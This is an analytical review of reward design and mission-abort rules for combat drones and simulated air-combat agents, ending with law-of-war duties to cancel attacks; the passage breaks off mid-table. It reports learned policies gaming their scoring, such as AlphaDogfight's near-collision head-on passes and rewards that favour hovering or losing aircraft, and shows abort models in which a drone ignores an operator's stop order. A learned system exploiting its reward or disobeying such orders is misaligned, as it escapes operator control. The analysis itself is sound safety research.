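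The air-to-air reward addresses a different problem, the effect of luck on learning. In this simulator, a missile that has flown 50 km or less always destroys the target it reaches, but one that has flown 71 km does so only 10% of the time. A binary reward therefore strengthens a tactic when a poor long-range shot happens to hit and weakens it when a good shot misses. Toubman instead used the probability of a kill as the reward and let the fight continue after each missile arrived. If the first missile had a 10% chance, it earned 0.1 and left 0.9 available. A second missile with an 80% chance then earned 80% of that, or 0.72. The win rate rose by 8 percentage points, the 12.6% relative improvement that Toubman reports.

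Dense rewards therefore aren't necessarily better, and removing chance from the score can matter more than scoring more often. Toubman cautions that three reward functions are too few to separate the two effects, and that other weights might have improved the domain reward's results.

None of the three rewards gives much credit for leaving a fight. An encounter that runs out of time after ten minutes counts as a defeat for the learning team. Under the domain reward, a defeated team earns up to 1/8 for the time it lasted and up to 1/8 for the share of its missiles it fired. A pair that avoids combat for the full ten minutes and fires no missiles scores 0.125, while a pair that fires all eight missiles and then loses an aircraft after five minutes scores 0.1875. This scoring may be reasonable for an opponent meant to give a trainee pilot a fight, but it would be a poor basis for an aircraft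 that needs to return.

### Head-on passes in AlphaDogfight

Heron's winning tactic is the best-known case of a combat policy taking advantage of its scoring. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, the software turned straight towards its opponent at the start of each fight, fired head-on and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Against other software, it scored 213 kills and lost 16 times. Either aircraft can damage the other in a head-on pass, so the tactic favours whichever aims better. Heron's developer told Aviation Week that steadier aim had won many of these exchanges.

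US training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and limit the angle from which they may take a gunshot. The simulation enforced neither rule, and both aircraft in the final broke them routinely. In real combat, pilots also have a reason to keep their distance, because they may fly into the wreckage of an enemy they destroy at very close range. A simulation in which damage depends only on geometry does not penalise that risk.

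Neither account gives Heron's reward function, so readers can't trace its near-collision tactic to a particular term. The tactic isn't clearly a fault. Banger, the pilot who lost, said he would love an autonomous aircraft to take that shot in a real fight against a single opponent. Whether the tactic is clever or exploits a loophole depends on how much the owner minds losing the aircraft, and the scoring had no term for that.

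In defensive situations, earlier versions of the software descended through the minimum permitted altitude almost half the time, which in a real aircraft could mean hitting the ground. Heron made eliminating this its priority before the final. In the fifth fight, Banger tried to exploit the old weakness by taking the combat down to that altitude, but the software stayed above it.

### What a reviewer can learn from a reward function

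In a few minutes, and without access to the trained policy, a reviewer can list every way an episode can end and add up the score for each. This shows that Tovarnov and Bykov's quadcopter gains nothing by escaping over the boundary, and that Toubman's domain reward can score a lost aircraft higher than an intact one. A reviewer can also check whether any term refers to a safe return or an operator's order. If none does, the reward gives the policy no direct incentive to return safely or follow orders. Anyone can also compare a shaping term with the theorem, as long as they check what happens to the potential when the episode ends.

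Reward functions are hard to compare by eye. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of changes that leave the best policies the same, and potential shaping is only one of them. Two functions that look quite different can therefore call for the same behaviour. A small difference can also change the behaviour a function calls for, as in Fu and Yang's distance term, where the error is a single missing symbol.

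The drone's behaviour also depends on parts of the system outside the reward function, such as the discount factor. In the Liège duel, a defender could hover beside the attacker and collect nearly 1 point per step without ever intercepting it. Hansen and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which would make hovering forever worth at most 100, so the 300 for an interception is the better choice. With the same reward function and a factor of 0.999, the limit would be 1,000, and hovering could be worth more than winning in a long enough episode.

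The published formula may also differ from the one the computer ran. Hansen and colleagues state that the attacker earns reward for approaching its target, but the printed formula uses the distance between the two drones, which would reward the attacker for flying towards the defender. This is probably a misprint, but only the code could confirm that.

Training can produce different policies even when the formula, discount factor and code are all correct. Khabibullaev and Dandekar repeated each of their experiments ten times from different random starting points. In one experiment, the potential followed the shortest open path to the goal, and the policy observed only a small area around itself. In some runs the policy got stuck in loops and never learned the task, although every run had the same reward function.

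## When does the arithmetic favour abandoning a mission?

A drone should turn back when doing so has a higher expected value than going on. That depends on the chance of success, the value of the mission, the cost of the aircraft and the safety of the route home. Reliability engineers, who study how and when machines fail, have developed this calculation in their work on mission-abort policies. *Mathematical modelling of mission-abort policies* (Rodrigues, Cavalcante and colleagues, 2023) reviews 59 articles on the subject, all but two from 2018 or later. Unmanned aircraft were the most common example, appearing in about 43% of the articles. The review found no evidence that anyone uses these policies in practice, so the models show what would be best under their own assumptions rather than what operators do.

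### The break-even chance of success

Suppose that completing the mission is worth V, losing the aircraft costs C, and breaking off is worth A. A is zero if the drone gets home safely with nothing gained. Assume also that failure means losing the aircraft, so a drone that goes on either succeeds, with probability p, or never returns. The expected value of going on is then

pV − (1 − p)C

The drone should go on only if this is greater than A, which rearranges to

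p > (A + C) / (V + C)

The right-hand side is the break-even chance of success. With a mission worth 10, it works out as follows:

| Case | Loss cost C | Abort value A | Continue only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly drone | 20 | 0 | 20/30 = 0.67 |
| Cheap drone | 2 | 0 | 2/12 = 0.17 |
| Costly drone, abort penalty of 5 | 20 | −5 | 15/30 = 0.50 |
| Costly drone, one return flight in five fails | 20 | −4 | 16/30 = 0.53 |

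If the chance of success is 40%, the expensive drone should turn back and the cheap one should carry on, although both face the same danger on the same mission.

Designers may add an abort penalty deliberately, to discourage a drone from giving up too easily, or create one by accident through reward shaping. A penalty of 5 lowers the costly drone's threshold to 0.5. It makes the cheap drone's threshold negative, because the penalty for turning back is now larger than the penalty of 2 for losing the aircraft. The cheap drone should therefore never turn back, however poor its chances.

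A dangerous route home also lowers the threshold, because turning back no longer guarantees that the aircraft survives, so a mission can be worth continuing even though it was not worth starting. The costly drone is safe on the ground, so it needs a 67% chance of success to justify take-off. Once it is in the air and has a one-in-five risk of being lost on the way back, a 53% chance is enough to justify continuing. *Optimal mission abort policy for the heterogeneous two-component system* (Levitin and Finkelstein, 2026) accordingly recommends not launching a mission if its expected loss, even with the best possible abort rule, is higher than the loss from not attempting it.

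The formula treats the choice as final, but a drone can continue for another minute and still turn back later, which makes continuing somewhat more attractive than the formula suggests. The chance of success also changes during the flight. *Optimal inspection timing in missions with expected profit-based abort policy* (Levitin and Xing, 2026) uses a fuller version of the same idea. An inspection during the mission reveals how much battering the system has taken, and the decision to continue or abort then depends on the expected profit, including operating costs and separate penalties for aborting and for failing.

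### Success against survival

Most mission-abort models calculate two probabilities for the whole flight. The mission success probability is the chance that the drone completes its task. The system loss probability is the chance that the drone fails to survive the trip out or back. The two need not add up to 1, because a drone can turn back and land safely, which counts towards neither, or complete its task and then crash on the way home, which counts towards both.

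A more cautious abort rule usually lowers both the probability of a crash and the probability of success. It calls back some aircraft that would have crashed and some that would have succeeded, because nobody can tell them apart at the time.

*Optimal Mission Abort Policy for Systems Operating in a Random Environment* (Levitin and Finkelstein, 2017) gives a simple rule for deciding when to abort. It models a drone on a 1,250 km surveillance flight through lightning. Each strike is a shock, an outside event that makes the aircraft more likely to fail for the rest of the flight. The drone aborts at the m-th shock if that shock arrives before a time ξ.

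The time limit, ξ, exists because turning back eventually stops helping. The drone flies at 212.5 km per hour and can divert to either of two emergency landing fields. After five hours, its destination is closer than any other landing site, so it should finish the mission even if lightning has damaged it badly. The route therefore determines ξ in this model, and the designer chooses only m. In a related paper, *Mission abort policy balancing the uncompleted mission penalty and system loss risk* (2018), the designer chooses both.

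To choose m, Levitin and Finkelstein minimise an expected cost:

C_F(1 − R) + C_L(1 − S)

R is the probability of mission success and S is the probability that the aircraft survives. C_F is the cost of failing the mission and C_L is the cost of losing the aircraft. The drone turns back after m strikes, and the best value of m falls as C_L rises, so a more expensive drone turns back after fewer strikes.

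The break-even formula is a special case of this one. If the drone goes on and must either succeed or crash, R and S both equal p. If it turns back, R is zero and S is r, the chance of getting home. Comparing the two costs shows that the drone should go on only if

p > r × C_L / (C_F + C_L)

With C_F at 10, C_L at 20 and r at 0.8, the threshold is 0.53, as in the table.

Aborting cannot always provide the safety a planner wants. In the lightning model, even turning back after the first shock could not keep survival above 90% when shocks were frequent and damaging enough.

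### The price of caution on a short flight

Levitin, Xing and Dai (2024), in *Optimizing time-varying performance and mission aborting policy in resource constrained missions*, quantify the trade-off for a small reconnaissance drone. It flies 10 km to photograph a target, sends the pictures, and then heads for the nearest of three landing sites. Electromagnetic interference causes an average of 5.7 shocks an hour on the way out and 4.2 on the return flight, which is at a lower altitude. The drone's protective filter gradually overheats, so its chance of surviving a shock falls from 90% for the first to 74% for the second and 61% for the third.

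Speed matters too. A faster flight gives shocks less time to arrive, but it uses more of the battery and leaves less for the return. The paper's optimisation therefore chooses the speed and the abort rule together:

| Policy | Mission success | Aircraft loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fly out at 67.6 km/h and never abort | 88.2% | 100% |
| Fly out at 58.8 km/h and never abort | 85.9% | 18% |
| Vary the speed; abort after any shock in the first 56% of the outward flight | 55.4% | 10% |
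| Vary the speed; abort after any shock in the first 81% of the outward flight | 43.5% | 9% |

The fastest policy drains the battery, so the drone reaches the target but can't get to a landing site. Slowing down a little saves most of the aircraft and has almost no effect on the mission success rate. Aborting lowers that rate far more. The outward flight takes about ten minutes, during which the drone receives roughly one shock on average and usually survives it, so turning back at the first shock gives up many flights that would have succeeded.

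These figures also show how valuable an aircraft must be, relative to the mission, to justify a more cautious policy. Moving from the second policy to the third reduces the success rate by 30.5 percentage points and the loss rate by 8. That is worthwhile only if losing the aircraft is at least 3.8 times as bad as failing the mission. Moving to the fourth policy reduces success by another 12 points and increases survival by one point, which is worthwhile only if losing the aircraft is about 12 times as bad as failing the mission. The second ratio is rough because the paper rounds survival to the nearest percentage point.

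Many planners would rather not assign a value to either outcome. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a common alternative: set a minimum survival probability, then maximise the chance of success. Levitin and colleagues use this method for the reconnaissance drone. But the choice of minimum still implies a relative value. Anyone who raises it from 90% to 91% for this drone is treating the aircraft as worth around 12 missions, perhaps without knowing it.

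### Another attempt and a safer return

Aborting is worth more if the drone can try again. *Multi-attempt missions with multiple rescue options* (Levitin, Xing and Dai, 2024) models a drone carrying three containers to a destination 120 km away. The penalty for losing the drone and its cargo is 130. When the penalty for failing to deliver is 100, the best policy is to turn back after any shock in the first half of the outward flight. When that penalty is 700 and the drone has only one attempt, it should never turn back.

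Allowing a second attempt changes this. The drone should turn back if a shock arrives in the first fifth of the first attempt, because it can return to base, replace its filter and set out again. On the second attempt, although the aircraft and the danger are the same, it should continue regardless of shocks because turning back would end any chance of a delivery.

The same drone can make its return safer by dropping containers, which lets it fly higher and faster. Levitin and colleagues compared this with a version that must keep its cargo and fly home through the same interference. They raised the penalty for losing the drone to 400, set the penalty for failing to deliver at 700 and allowed up to five attempts. When the drone's resistance to shocks wore out fastest, removing the safer return shortened the period for aborting from the first 40% of each outward flight to the first 30% and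 raised the expected loss from 775 to 833.

A shortage of staff can also delay a drone's return. Levitin and Finkelstein's 2026 paper describes two delivery drones that descend to a low altitude when they abort, where a technician has to steer them around obstacles. With only one control station, the second drone that needs to turn back must continue its mission until the technician has finished with the first, and by then it may do better to complete the delivery. The paper's numerical example replaces the drones with computer systems under attack by hackers. When rescues took longer in that example, the best rule was riskier and allowed aborting for a shorter time.

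### When the drone doesn't know its own condition

Counting shocks works well only if the drone detects every shock and the designer knows roughly how often they arrive, and neither is certain. Luo, Xing and Levitin (2025) point out in *Optimal mission aborting under imperfect shock detection* that real detectors miss some shocks and report others that never happened.

*A new self-adaptive mission aborting policy* (Levitin, Xing and Dai, 2024) presents a rule that uses the gaps between shocks to deal with an unknown shock rate. An early first shock suggests a dangerous environment, so the drone turns back. If the first shock comes late, the drone goes on, but it turns back if a second follows too soon. The rule helped only slightly in the paper's delivery example. When the required survival probability under the worst conditions was 89%, it raised the average success rate from 88.6% to 90.0%.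 When the requirement was 91%, the gain was less than one percentage point.

Sun, Hu and Ye (2025), in *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring*, object more generally to counting shocks, arguing that shocks are hard to define in practice and that their size often matters. In an earlier paper, *Designing mission abort strategies based on early-warning information*, Yang, Sun and Ye (2020) had based the decision on a warning signal instead. Depending on when the signal arrived, the operator would either abort at once or ignore it. But that model did not allow for false or missed alarms.

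In the 2025 model, the aircraft is healthy, defective or failed. A failure is obvious, but the software has only noisy sensor readings to tell a defective aircraft from a healthy one. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, like the air combat problems in which a policy sees only part of the situation. After each reading, the software updates its belief, which is the probability that the aircraft is defective given all the readings so far. It then either aborts or waits for the next reading. As in the lightning model, the only costs are for failing the mission and losing the system.

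Sun and colleagues prove that aborting is never worthwhile after some point in the mission. Before that point, in the simplest version of their model, aborting is best only when the estimated probability of a defect is within a certain range. The top of that range is below 100%, so a confirmed defect is not enough to justify turning back.

The break-even formula can favour continuing even when a defective drone will probably fail its mission. Suppose the drone has a 30% chance of finishing the mission and only a 40% chance of getting home if it turns back. With a mission worth 10 and an aircraft worth 20, the threshold for continuing is a 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.27 chance of success, so the drone should go on. Turning back would give up the mission and probably lose the aircraft as well.

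When to abandon a mission also depends on how a defect turns into a failure. Sun and colleagues tested a case in which failures tended to come either early or late after a defect appeared. Using a simpler model that ignored this pattern raised costs by nearly 20%.

### Learning when to abort

A shock count or a belief about one defect contains little information, but a group of drones, or one drone with several jobs, can be in far more situations than a designer could list. Researchers have used deep reinforcement learning to handle these situations. *A Dynamic mission abort policy for the swarm executing missions* (2023) applies it to a swarm whose members' condition changes during the mission.

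Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic multi-task selective execution policy considering stochastic dependence*, train a policy for a drone with several reconnaissance tasks. The policy picks the next task or aborts based on the drone's health, its location and the tasks already completed. Action masking prevents it from choosing a completed task again. Under this policy, the drone can give up part of a mission, for instance by skipping a distant task and completing a nearer one, whereas a single-task model only allows it to continue or go home.

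The resulting rule, like other learned policies, is harder to inspect than a written one such as "turn back after a shock in the first half of the flight".

### Costs that nobody entered

Harm to bystanders changes the threshold only if the designer includes a penalty for it. Suppose a successful attack would also injure people near the target, and the designer sets the penalty at 5. Success is then worth 5 instead of 10, and the costly drone's threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.8. A penalty of 10 raises the threshold to 1 for both the costly and the cheap drone, so neither should attack. Without a penalty, the thresholds stay at 0.67 and 0.17 however many people are near the target.

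Some models can account for such harm. *Optimal aborting and performance policy in resource constrained missions* (Luo, Xing and Levitin, 2026) lets the penalty for failure vary between phases of a mission. A designer could use this to penalise a crash over a town more heavily than one over the sea. But the model would still weigh harm against the mission's value, so a valuable enough mission could outweigh any penalty, whereas the law forbids some attacks whatever they would achieve.

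The shock models also have no thinking opponent. Lightning and stray interference arrive at random, whatever the drone's abort rule, but an air-defence crew chooses when to fire and may wait until the drone is close. If the crew learns that the drone turns back after its first shock, the crew can stop the mission with one harmless shock, so a rule that is best against lightning could be easy to exploit in combat. Researchers have started to address hostile settings. Levitin and Finkelstein cite a 2021 model by Zhu and colleagues that accounts for the range of a target's defences, and *Dynamic Mission Execution and Abort for Unmanned Swarms in Adversarial Environments* (2026) applies deep reinforcement learning to swarms that face adversaries.

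The models by Levitin, Sun and their colleagues also leave out operators' orders. A drone aborts because of a shock count, the time or its belief about a defect, and an order to stop changes none of these. The obvious way to add such an order is to set the mission's value to zero. This works if aborting carries no penalty, because the threshold becomes C/C = 1 and the drone always turns back.

With the abort penalty of 5, however, the costly drone's threshold is only 15/20 = 0.75. If it had an 80% chance of surviving the rest of the mission, it would continue a task now worth nothing. The cheap drone would continue whatever its chances. A dangerous route home causes the same problem even without a penalty, since a one-in-five risk of loss gives the costly drone a threshold of 0.8. Continuing might even be the best way to save the aircraft, but it would still disobey the order.

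## What happened when simulated aircraft were trained to break off?

Mission-abort models calculate when an aircraft should turn back, and combat simulations can test whether it learns to do so under fire. The most detailed test is the May 2025 study of fight, escape and commander policies by Selmonaj and colleagues, a Swiss team. Their aircraft learned to flee, but only temporarily. The simulation has no home base and counts any aircraft that crosses the edge of the map as destroyed, so no aircraft can abandon the mission and survive.

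### Rewards for fighting and fleeing

The study uses two types of aircraft. One is agile and carries rockets as well as a cannon with a range of 2 km. The other turns more slowly and has no rockets, but its cannon reaches 4.5 km. A team wins by destroying all its opponents and loses when it has no aircraft left. If both sides still have aircraft when time runs out, the result is a draw.

The fight policy earns 1 to 2 points for a kill. It loses 2 for getting shot down, 2 for shooting down a teammate and 5 for crossing the edge of the map. Selmonaj and colleagues chose these values so that failures would outweigh successes. An aircraft that destroys two opponents and then leaves the map ends with a negative score. The escape policy has the same three penalties and no way to earn points, so its best possible score is zero.

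The fight policy trained in five stages, first against motionless targets, then against randomly moving ones, scripted opponents and earlier versions of itself. The escape policy trained first against the scripted opponents and then against the finished fight policy. The instructions for *hhmarl 2D*, the team's public code, describe the escape policy's last stage as recommended but not crucial. Without it, the escape policy trains only against scripted opponents.

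### Less friendly fire, more draws

In the basic fight reward, only the shooter loses points for friendly fire. Selmonaj and colleagues also tried taking 2 points from the victim. Friendly-fire incidents fell, kills and losses fell slightly, and draws rose notably, which the researchers interpreted as more cautious behaviour. They kept the original reward because accepting some risk of friendly fire gave better combat results.

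The extra penalty probably makes close combat less attractive in two ways, although it does not directly reward retreat. A victim cannot stop a teammate from firing, but it can learn to stay out of the way, which often means hanging back. Aircraft of the same type also share one policy, so that policy loses 4 points instead of 2 when the shooter and victim are the same type. Whether fewer friendly-fire deaths are worth more draws depends on what losses are acceptable, but here the choice was based on win rate.

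A Stanford student project, *MiniHedgemony Asymmetric Reward Structures in Self Play Wargames*, found something similar in a wargame without aircraft. Rewards that weighed losses more heavily led to more timeouts and more passive play, and in some runs both sides learned to protect their scores instead of competing. The games differ so much that this is weak evidence, but it makes it less likely that the Swiss draws were peculiar to one simulator.

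A third version of the fight reward, which gave each aircraft half of its teammates' rewards on top of its own, performed worst. The agile aircraft earned more than before and the slower ones less, and Selmonaj and colleagues suspected that some aircraft were leaving the fighting to others. Dantas and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about team rewards, but from informal tests of a different kind of fight, so the two results don't settle whether they help. Selmonaj and colleagues' result suggests that sharing rewards could make aircraft break off too readily, because an aircraft rewarded for its teammates' kills has less reason to stay in the fight.

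One term of the fight reward is puzzling. The printed formula for a kill is

kill reward = angle term + (c_max − c_rem) / c_max

where c_max is the ammunition at the start and c_rem is what remains. According to the text, the second term encourages efficiency. As printed, it does the opposite, adding nothing for a kill with full magazines and almost 1 for a kill with the last round. The conference version, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering*, has the same formula. The team's October 2025 follow-up drops the term and deducts 0.1 for every shot, which clearly does favour economy. The earlier formula may therefore be a misprint, with c_rem standing for rounds fired, or the software may really have rewarded waste. The papers don't settle which.

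### A bonus for keeping away

An obvious way to teach an aircraft to flee is to reward distance. Selmonaj and colleagues compared three rewards for the escape policy:

| Escape reward | Added to the penalties | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties only | Nothing | Longest survival |
| Distance | +0.1 per step beyond 13 km from opponents, −0.1 per step within 6 km | Slightly shorter survival |
| Distance and speed | The same, but the bonus also requires more than 600 knots and the deduction less than 300 | The most defeats; aircraft often flew off the map |

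In the last version, the slower type of aircraft could never earn the bonus under the rule as printed, because its top speed is 600 knots.

Selmonaj and colleagues explain the poor results by the way small rewards add up. An aircraft that keeps its distance for 21 steps collects 2.1 points, which outweighs the penalty of 2 for getting shot down, and an episode could last 300 steps. Discounting makes the imbalance worse. Training used a discount factor of 0.95, which reduces a late penalty more than the early bonuses. An aircraft that collects the bonus for n steps and then gets shot down has a return of

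2(1 − 0.95ⁿ) − 2 × 0.95ⁿ = 2 − 4 × 0.95ⁿ

This is positive from n = 14 onwards.

A positive total doesn't by itself make getting shot down attractive, though, because an aircraft that survives goes on collecting. The deduction for being close may explain more. Suppose an opponent stays within 6 km for k steps and then shoots the aircraft down. The return is

−2(1 − 0.95ᵏ) − 2 × 0.95ᵏ = −2

whatever the value of k. Holding out for 50 steps scores exactly the same as getting shot down at once. With penalties only, the return is −2 × 0.95ᵏ, which is just −0.15 after 50 steps, so every extra step of survival helps. The distance reward therefore removes the incentive to hold out unless the aircraft has a real chance of getting clear. Selmonaj and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the shorter survival times.

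The 2023 version had a more basic flaw in that it did not penalize being shot down. Its distance bonus and deduction were only 0.01 per step, but an aircraft with an opponent close behind and no way to escape still scored better if it was shot down quickly than if the chase went on, because being shot down ended the deductions.

The escape policy that used the penalties-only reward then faced the finished fight policy. In fights of up to three against three, the whole fleeing team survived more than half the time. Larger teams survived intact less often. Part of this drop comes from the measure itself, which counts a team as surviving only if it loses no aircraft. If each of three aircraft had an 80% chance of surviving, independently of the others, all three would survive about half the time.

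### How often the commander chose escape

The commander policy gives each aircraft a new command at least every ten steps, in episodes of 500 steps. It does so sooner if any aircraft is destroyed, if one of its own comes within 5 km of the edge of the map, or if an aircraft on either side gets into a good firing position. An aircraft told to escape therefore breaks off only temporarily. It stays on the map, and the next command may well send it back to fight.

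Selmonaj and colleagues trained 16 versions of the commander and tested each in 1,000 fights of three against three. Both sides had the same ammunition. The opponents had no commander and chose at random between fighting and fleeing, with a 75% chance of fighting. The best version won 63.7% of its fights, lost 16.2% and drew the rest. Escape made up 12.9% of its commands, compared with a range of 6.3% to 31.6% across all 16 versions.

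It would be easy to read that range as the effect of different rewards, but the versions differed in four ways, and reward was only one of them. Averaging the published results over the eight versions on each side of each comparison gives a clearer picture:

| Comparison | Escape commands | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Commander picks which enemy to attack / aircraft always attacks the nearest | 13.1% / 26.3% | 56.3% / 48.5% |
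| Extra reward for good choices / no extra reward | 18.4% / 21.1% | 53.7% / 51.0% |
| Commander observes two enemies / three enemies | 20.4% / 19.0% | 56.2% / 48.6% |
| Separate decision for each aircraft / one joint decision for the team | 20.2% / 19.2% | 50.5% / 54.3% |

The list of options made by far the largest difference. When the commander could not pick a target, it chose escape twice as often. This may be partly because it had fewer attack options. A commander that picks at random between one attack option and one escape option escapes half the time. With two possible targets it escapes a third of the time, and with three, a quarter. Training reduced escape below those levels in every version, but it may not have erased the difference in starting points. The win rates suggest that being able to pick a target also makes attacking more effective, which leaves fewer reasons to escape.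 In either case, the share of escape commands is a poor measure of how cautious a reward has made the commander.

The extra reward also encouraged some retreats directly. The commander earned 0.1 for choosing escape when an opponent within 5 km was pointing at the aircraft and the aircraft was facing elsewhere. It earned the same for choosing attack when the aircraft was nearly facing an opponent within 5 km. The designers had specified one position in which to retreat, so the commander did not have to learn this from its losses. Even so, the extra reward lowered the share of escape commands in seven of the eight matched pairs, possibly because good attacking positions came up more often.

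The bonus is harder to defend in head-on encounters. When two aircraft pointed at each other at close range, attacking earned the bonus and escaping did not. Yet in an earlier test of the fight policy, Selmonaj and colleagues found that most of the remaining losses came from these encounters, in which both aircraft fired and each was equally likely to destroy the other. The bonus therefore favoured attacking where breaking off might have saved aircraft.

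Versions that issued more escape commands drew more fights but did not lose fewer. On average, the versions that always attacked the nearest enemy drew 30.4% of their fights and lost 21.1%, while those that could pick a target drew 23.9% and lost 19.8%. A defeat means the loss of the whole team, but a draw could leave one aircraft flying or all three. The average number of surviving aircraft would therefore be more useful for judging whether breaking off helps aircraft survive, but the results don't include it. The table also doesn't show how much the results varied across repeated training runs, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

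### Retreats without a command

When reviewing individual fights, Selmonaj and colleagues noticed that some aircraft fled while the fight policy was in control, even though their side heavily outnumbered the enemy. They treat this as a possible failure, since only the commander was supposed to decide when to flee, and suggest that the aircraft had trained too little in lopsided fights. Such a retreat would look like a survival abort, but it may just be an undertrained network's response to an unfamiliar situation, with no calculation of danger involved.

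The team also trained a single policy to handle both fighting and fleeing, with no commander, and it did much worse. This is some evidence for keeping the decision to break off separate from the flying, but the single policy also differed in other ways. It skipped the staged training, and its reward included 0.1 per step for staying more than 13 km from the enemy. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying at that distance indefinitely is worth 0.1 / 0.05 = 2 points, as much as the best possible kill, so the reward did little to encourage the policy to approach the enemy.

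### Engage, attack or defend

In the October 2025 follow-up, Selmonaj and colleagues moved to three dimensions, with realistic flight physics and two real aircraft types, the F-16 and the older, slower A-4 Skyhawk. Both carried only cannons. The commander now had three policies to choose from:

| Policy | What it earns reward for | Share of commands, 3 against 3 | Share of commands, 10 against 10 |
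|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | Getting behind the enemy and pointing at it | 20% | 21% |
| Attack | Destroying the enemy, with most points for a shot from directly behind | 76% | 72% |
| Defend | Increasing the distance to the enemy | 4% | 7% |

All three lose 5 points for crashing, leaving the map or getting shot down, and 0.1 points for each shot they fire. This last penalty gives a fleeing aircraft a reason to hold fire, which the earlier escape policy lacked.

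The defend reward also corrects the old distance bonus. It is a shaping reward that scores only the change in distance, as a fraction of the map's size, so an aircraft that stays far away earns nothing more. An aircraft can earn only about 1 point this way over a whole flight, so distance can no longer make up for losing the aircraft.

The commander had a simpler reward than in the earlier study. It earned 1 to 5 points for a kill, lost 5 for a lost aircraft, and got no points for choosing any particular option. Its retreats are therefore better evidence of learned behaviour than the earlier ones. The commander rarely retreated. In three-against-three fights, it won 90% of the time and chose defend for 4% of its commands. With ten aircraft on each side, it won 83% of the time and chose defend for 7%.

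These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier 12.9%, because the aircraft, weapons and opponents had all changed. Tests also ran ten times as long as training episodes, since larger fights otherwise mostly ended in draws. The engage option may also have replaced some retreats, because it lets an aircraft reposition without attacking. The authors describe the shift towards engage and defend in larger fights as growing caution. When they trained the commander with a different learning algorithm, defend rose from 4% to 6%, but attack also rose, from 56% to 61%. So the choice of algorithm affected the balance between attack and engage at least as much as the size of the fight did.

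The follow-up does not examine when the commander chose defend. Those few commands might have come in hopeless positions, where retreat made sense, or during routine manoeuvres. In a companion paper, *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025) adapt methods for explaining learned behaviour to simulated air combat, and argue that the lack of explanations limits military use. To know whether a retreat was justified, an operator needs that kind of analysis rather than a count of commands.

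### Dodging a missile or going home

Most other work on survival concerns dodging a missile. *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (2025) trains an aircraft to escape a missile that it detects only at short range. A pilot may evade a missile mid-mission and then continue, so learning to evade is different from learning to abort. Of the 22 studies that Pierron and Lahire tabulate, two include missile evasion as a task. Two others include strike missions in which the aircraft must avoid missiles on the way to a particular point, so evasion is part of carrying out the mission.

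Turning for home is a different decision, and researchers have mostly left it to written rules, as in the Brazilian simulator. New open environments for combat beyond visual range could make experiments easier. *BVR Sim* (2026), for example, separates tactical decisions from keeping the aircraft stable, so a policy can learn tactics without also learning to fly. It describes decisions in this kind of combat as often irreversible, which makes the timing of a withdrawal especially important.

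No published simulation of armed aircraft is known to train a policy to abandon its assigned mission and go home. None of the tasks in Pierron and Lahire's table involves this, and neither do the Swiss or Brazilian simulations. Such a study may still exist, because Pierron and Lahire don't claim to be exhaustive and their table has at least one error. It lists the 2023 Swiss study as combat beyond visual range, but the study's own paper describes it as within visual range.

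The closest work is reliability engineers' research on learned abort policies for reconnaissance drones and swarms. A combat version would need to include the home position in the aircraft's observations and let an episode end in a safe return, with its own score. Researchers could then compare the trained policy's choices with the break-even chance of success, and count the missions it abandoned too early and the aircraft it lost by staying too long.

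## Can a machine cancel an attack on legal or ethical grounds?

An attack that was lawful when ordered can become unlawful before the weapon arrives. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, therefore requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does. They must do the same if the attack can be expected to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross also lists this duty as Rule 19 of customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty.

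The principle of distinction allows attacks on combatants and military objectives but not on civilians or civilian objects. It also protects fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The legal status of a person or object can change quickly. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way.

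Under the principle of proportionality, a lawful attack may harm some civilians, but the harm must not be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". That advantage depends on the wider battle, so an amount of harm that is justified in destroying one bridge can be excessive in destroying an identical one.

*Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) describes two aborted attacks from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. In the first, NATO planners had already attacked a convoy several times when they began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces seldom travelled in such large groups. They suspended the attack for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and called off the attack when they learned that the convoy included both civilian and military vehicles. In the second, a pilot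 who had begun attacking a radar site noticed a church nearby and diverted the weapon into the woods. Both aborts began when someone noticed a fact that was not in the plan.

### Who cancels when nobody is watching?

Article 57 assigns some duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but it does not specify who must cancel one. Quéguiner reads the duty to cancel as binding everyone involved, above all the people carrying out the attack, because they have first-hand information. A crew that finds a red cross on its assigned target must suspend the attack, report what it has observed and ask for confirmation. If no confirmation comes, the attack stays suspended, even if it was ordered in advance.

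When humans are out of the loop, a drone has no crew to cancel an attack. The ICRC holds that people can't pass the duty to a machine, so whoever activates the weapon must judge in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and time it is active, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee. Some lawyers argue instead that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it, so a weapon could one day do it just as well.

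On the ICRC's reading, the commander bears the duty to cancel an attack. But if an ambulance arrives after launch, the drone's sensors may register it while the commander has no way of knowing. Either the commander uses the weapon only where nothing important is likely to change, as the ICRC recommends, or engineers build the system to stop the attack on the commander's behalf. They can do this with a penalty in the reward, a constraint on the policy during training, or a separate check that can veto the policy's actions.

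### Penalties, budgets and bans

Suppose a commander has ruled out any strike that would hit an ambulance. A simulated drone finds target A, worth 10 points, on 19 flights out of 20, and target B, worth 100 points, on the remaining flight. Attacking either target would also hit an ambulance.

| Rule given to the drone | Target A, worth 10 | Target B, worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
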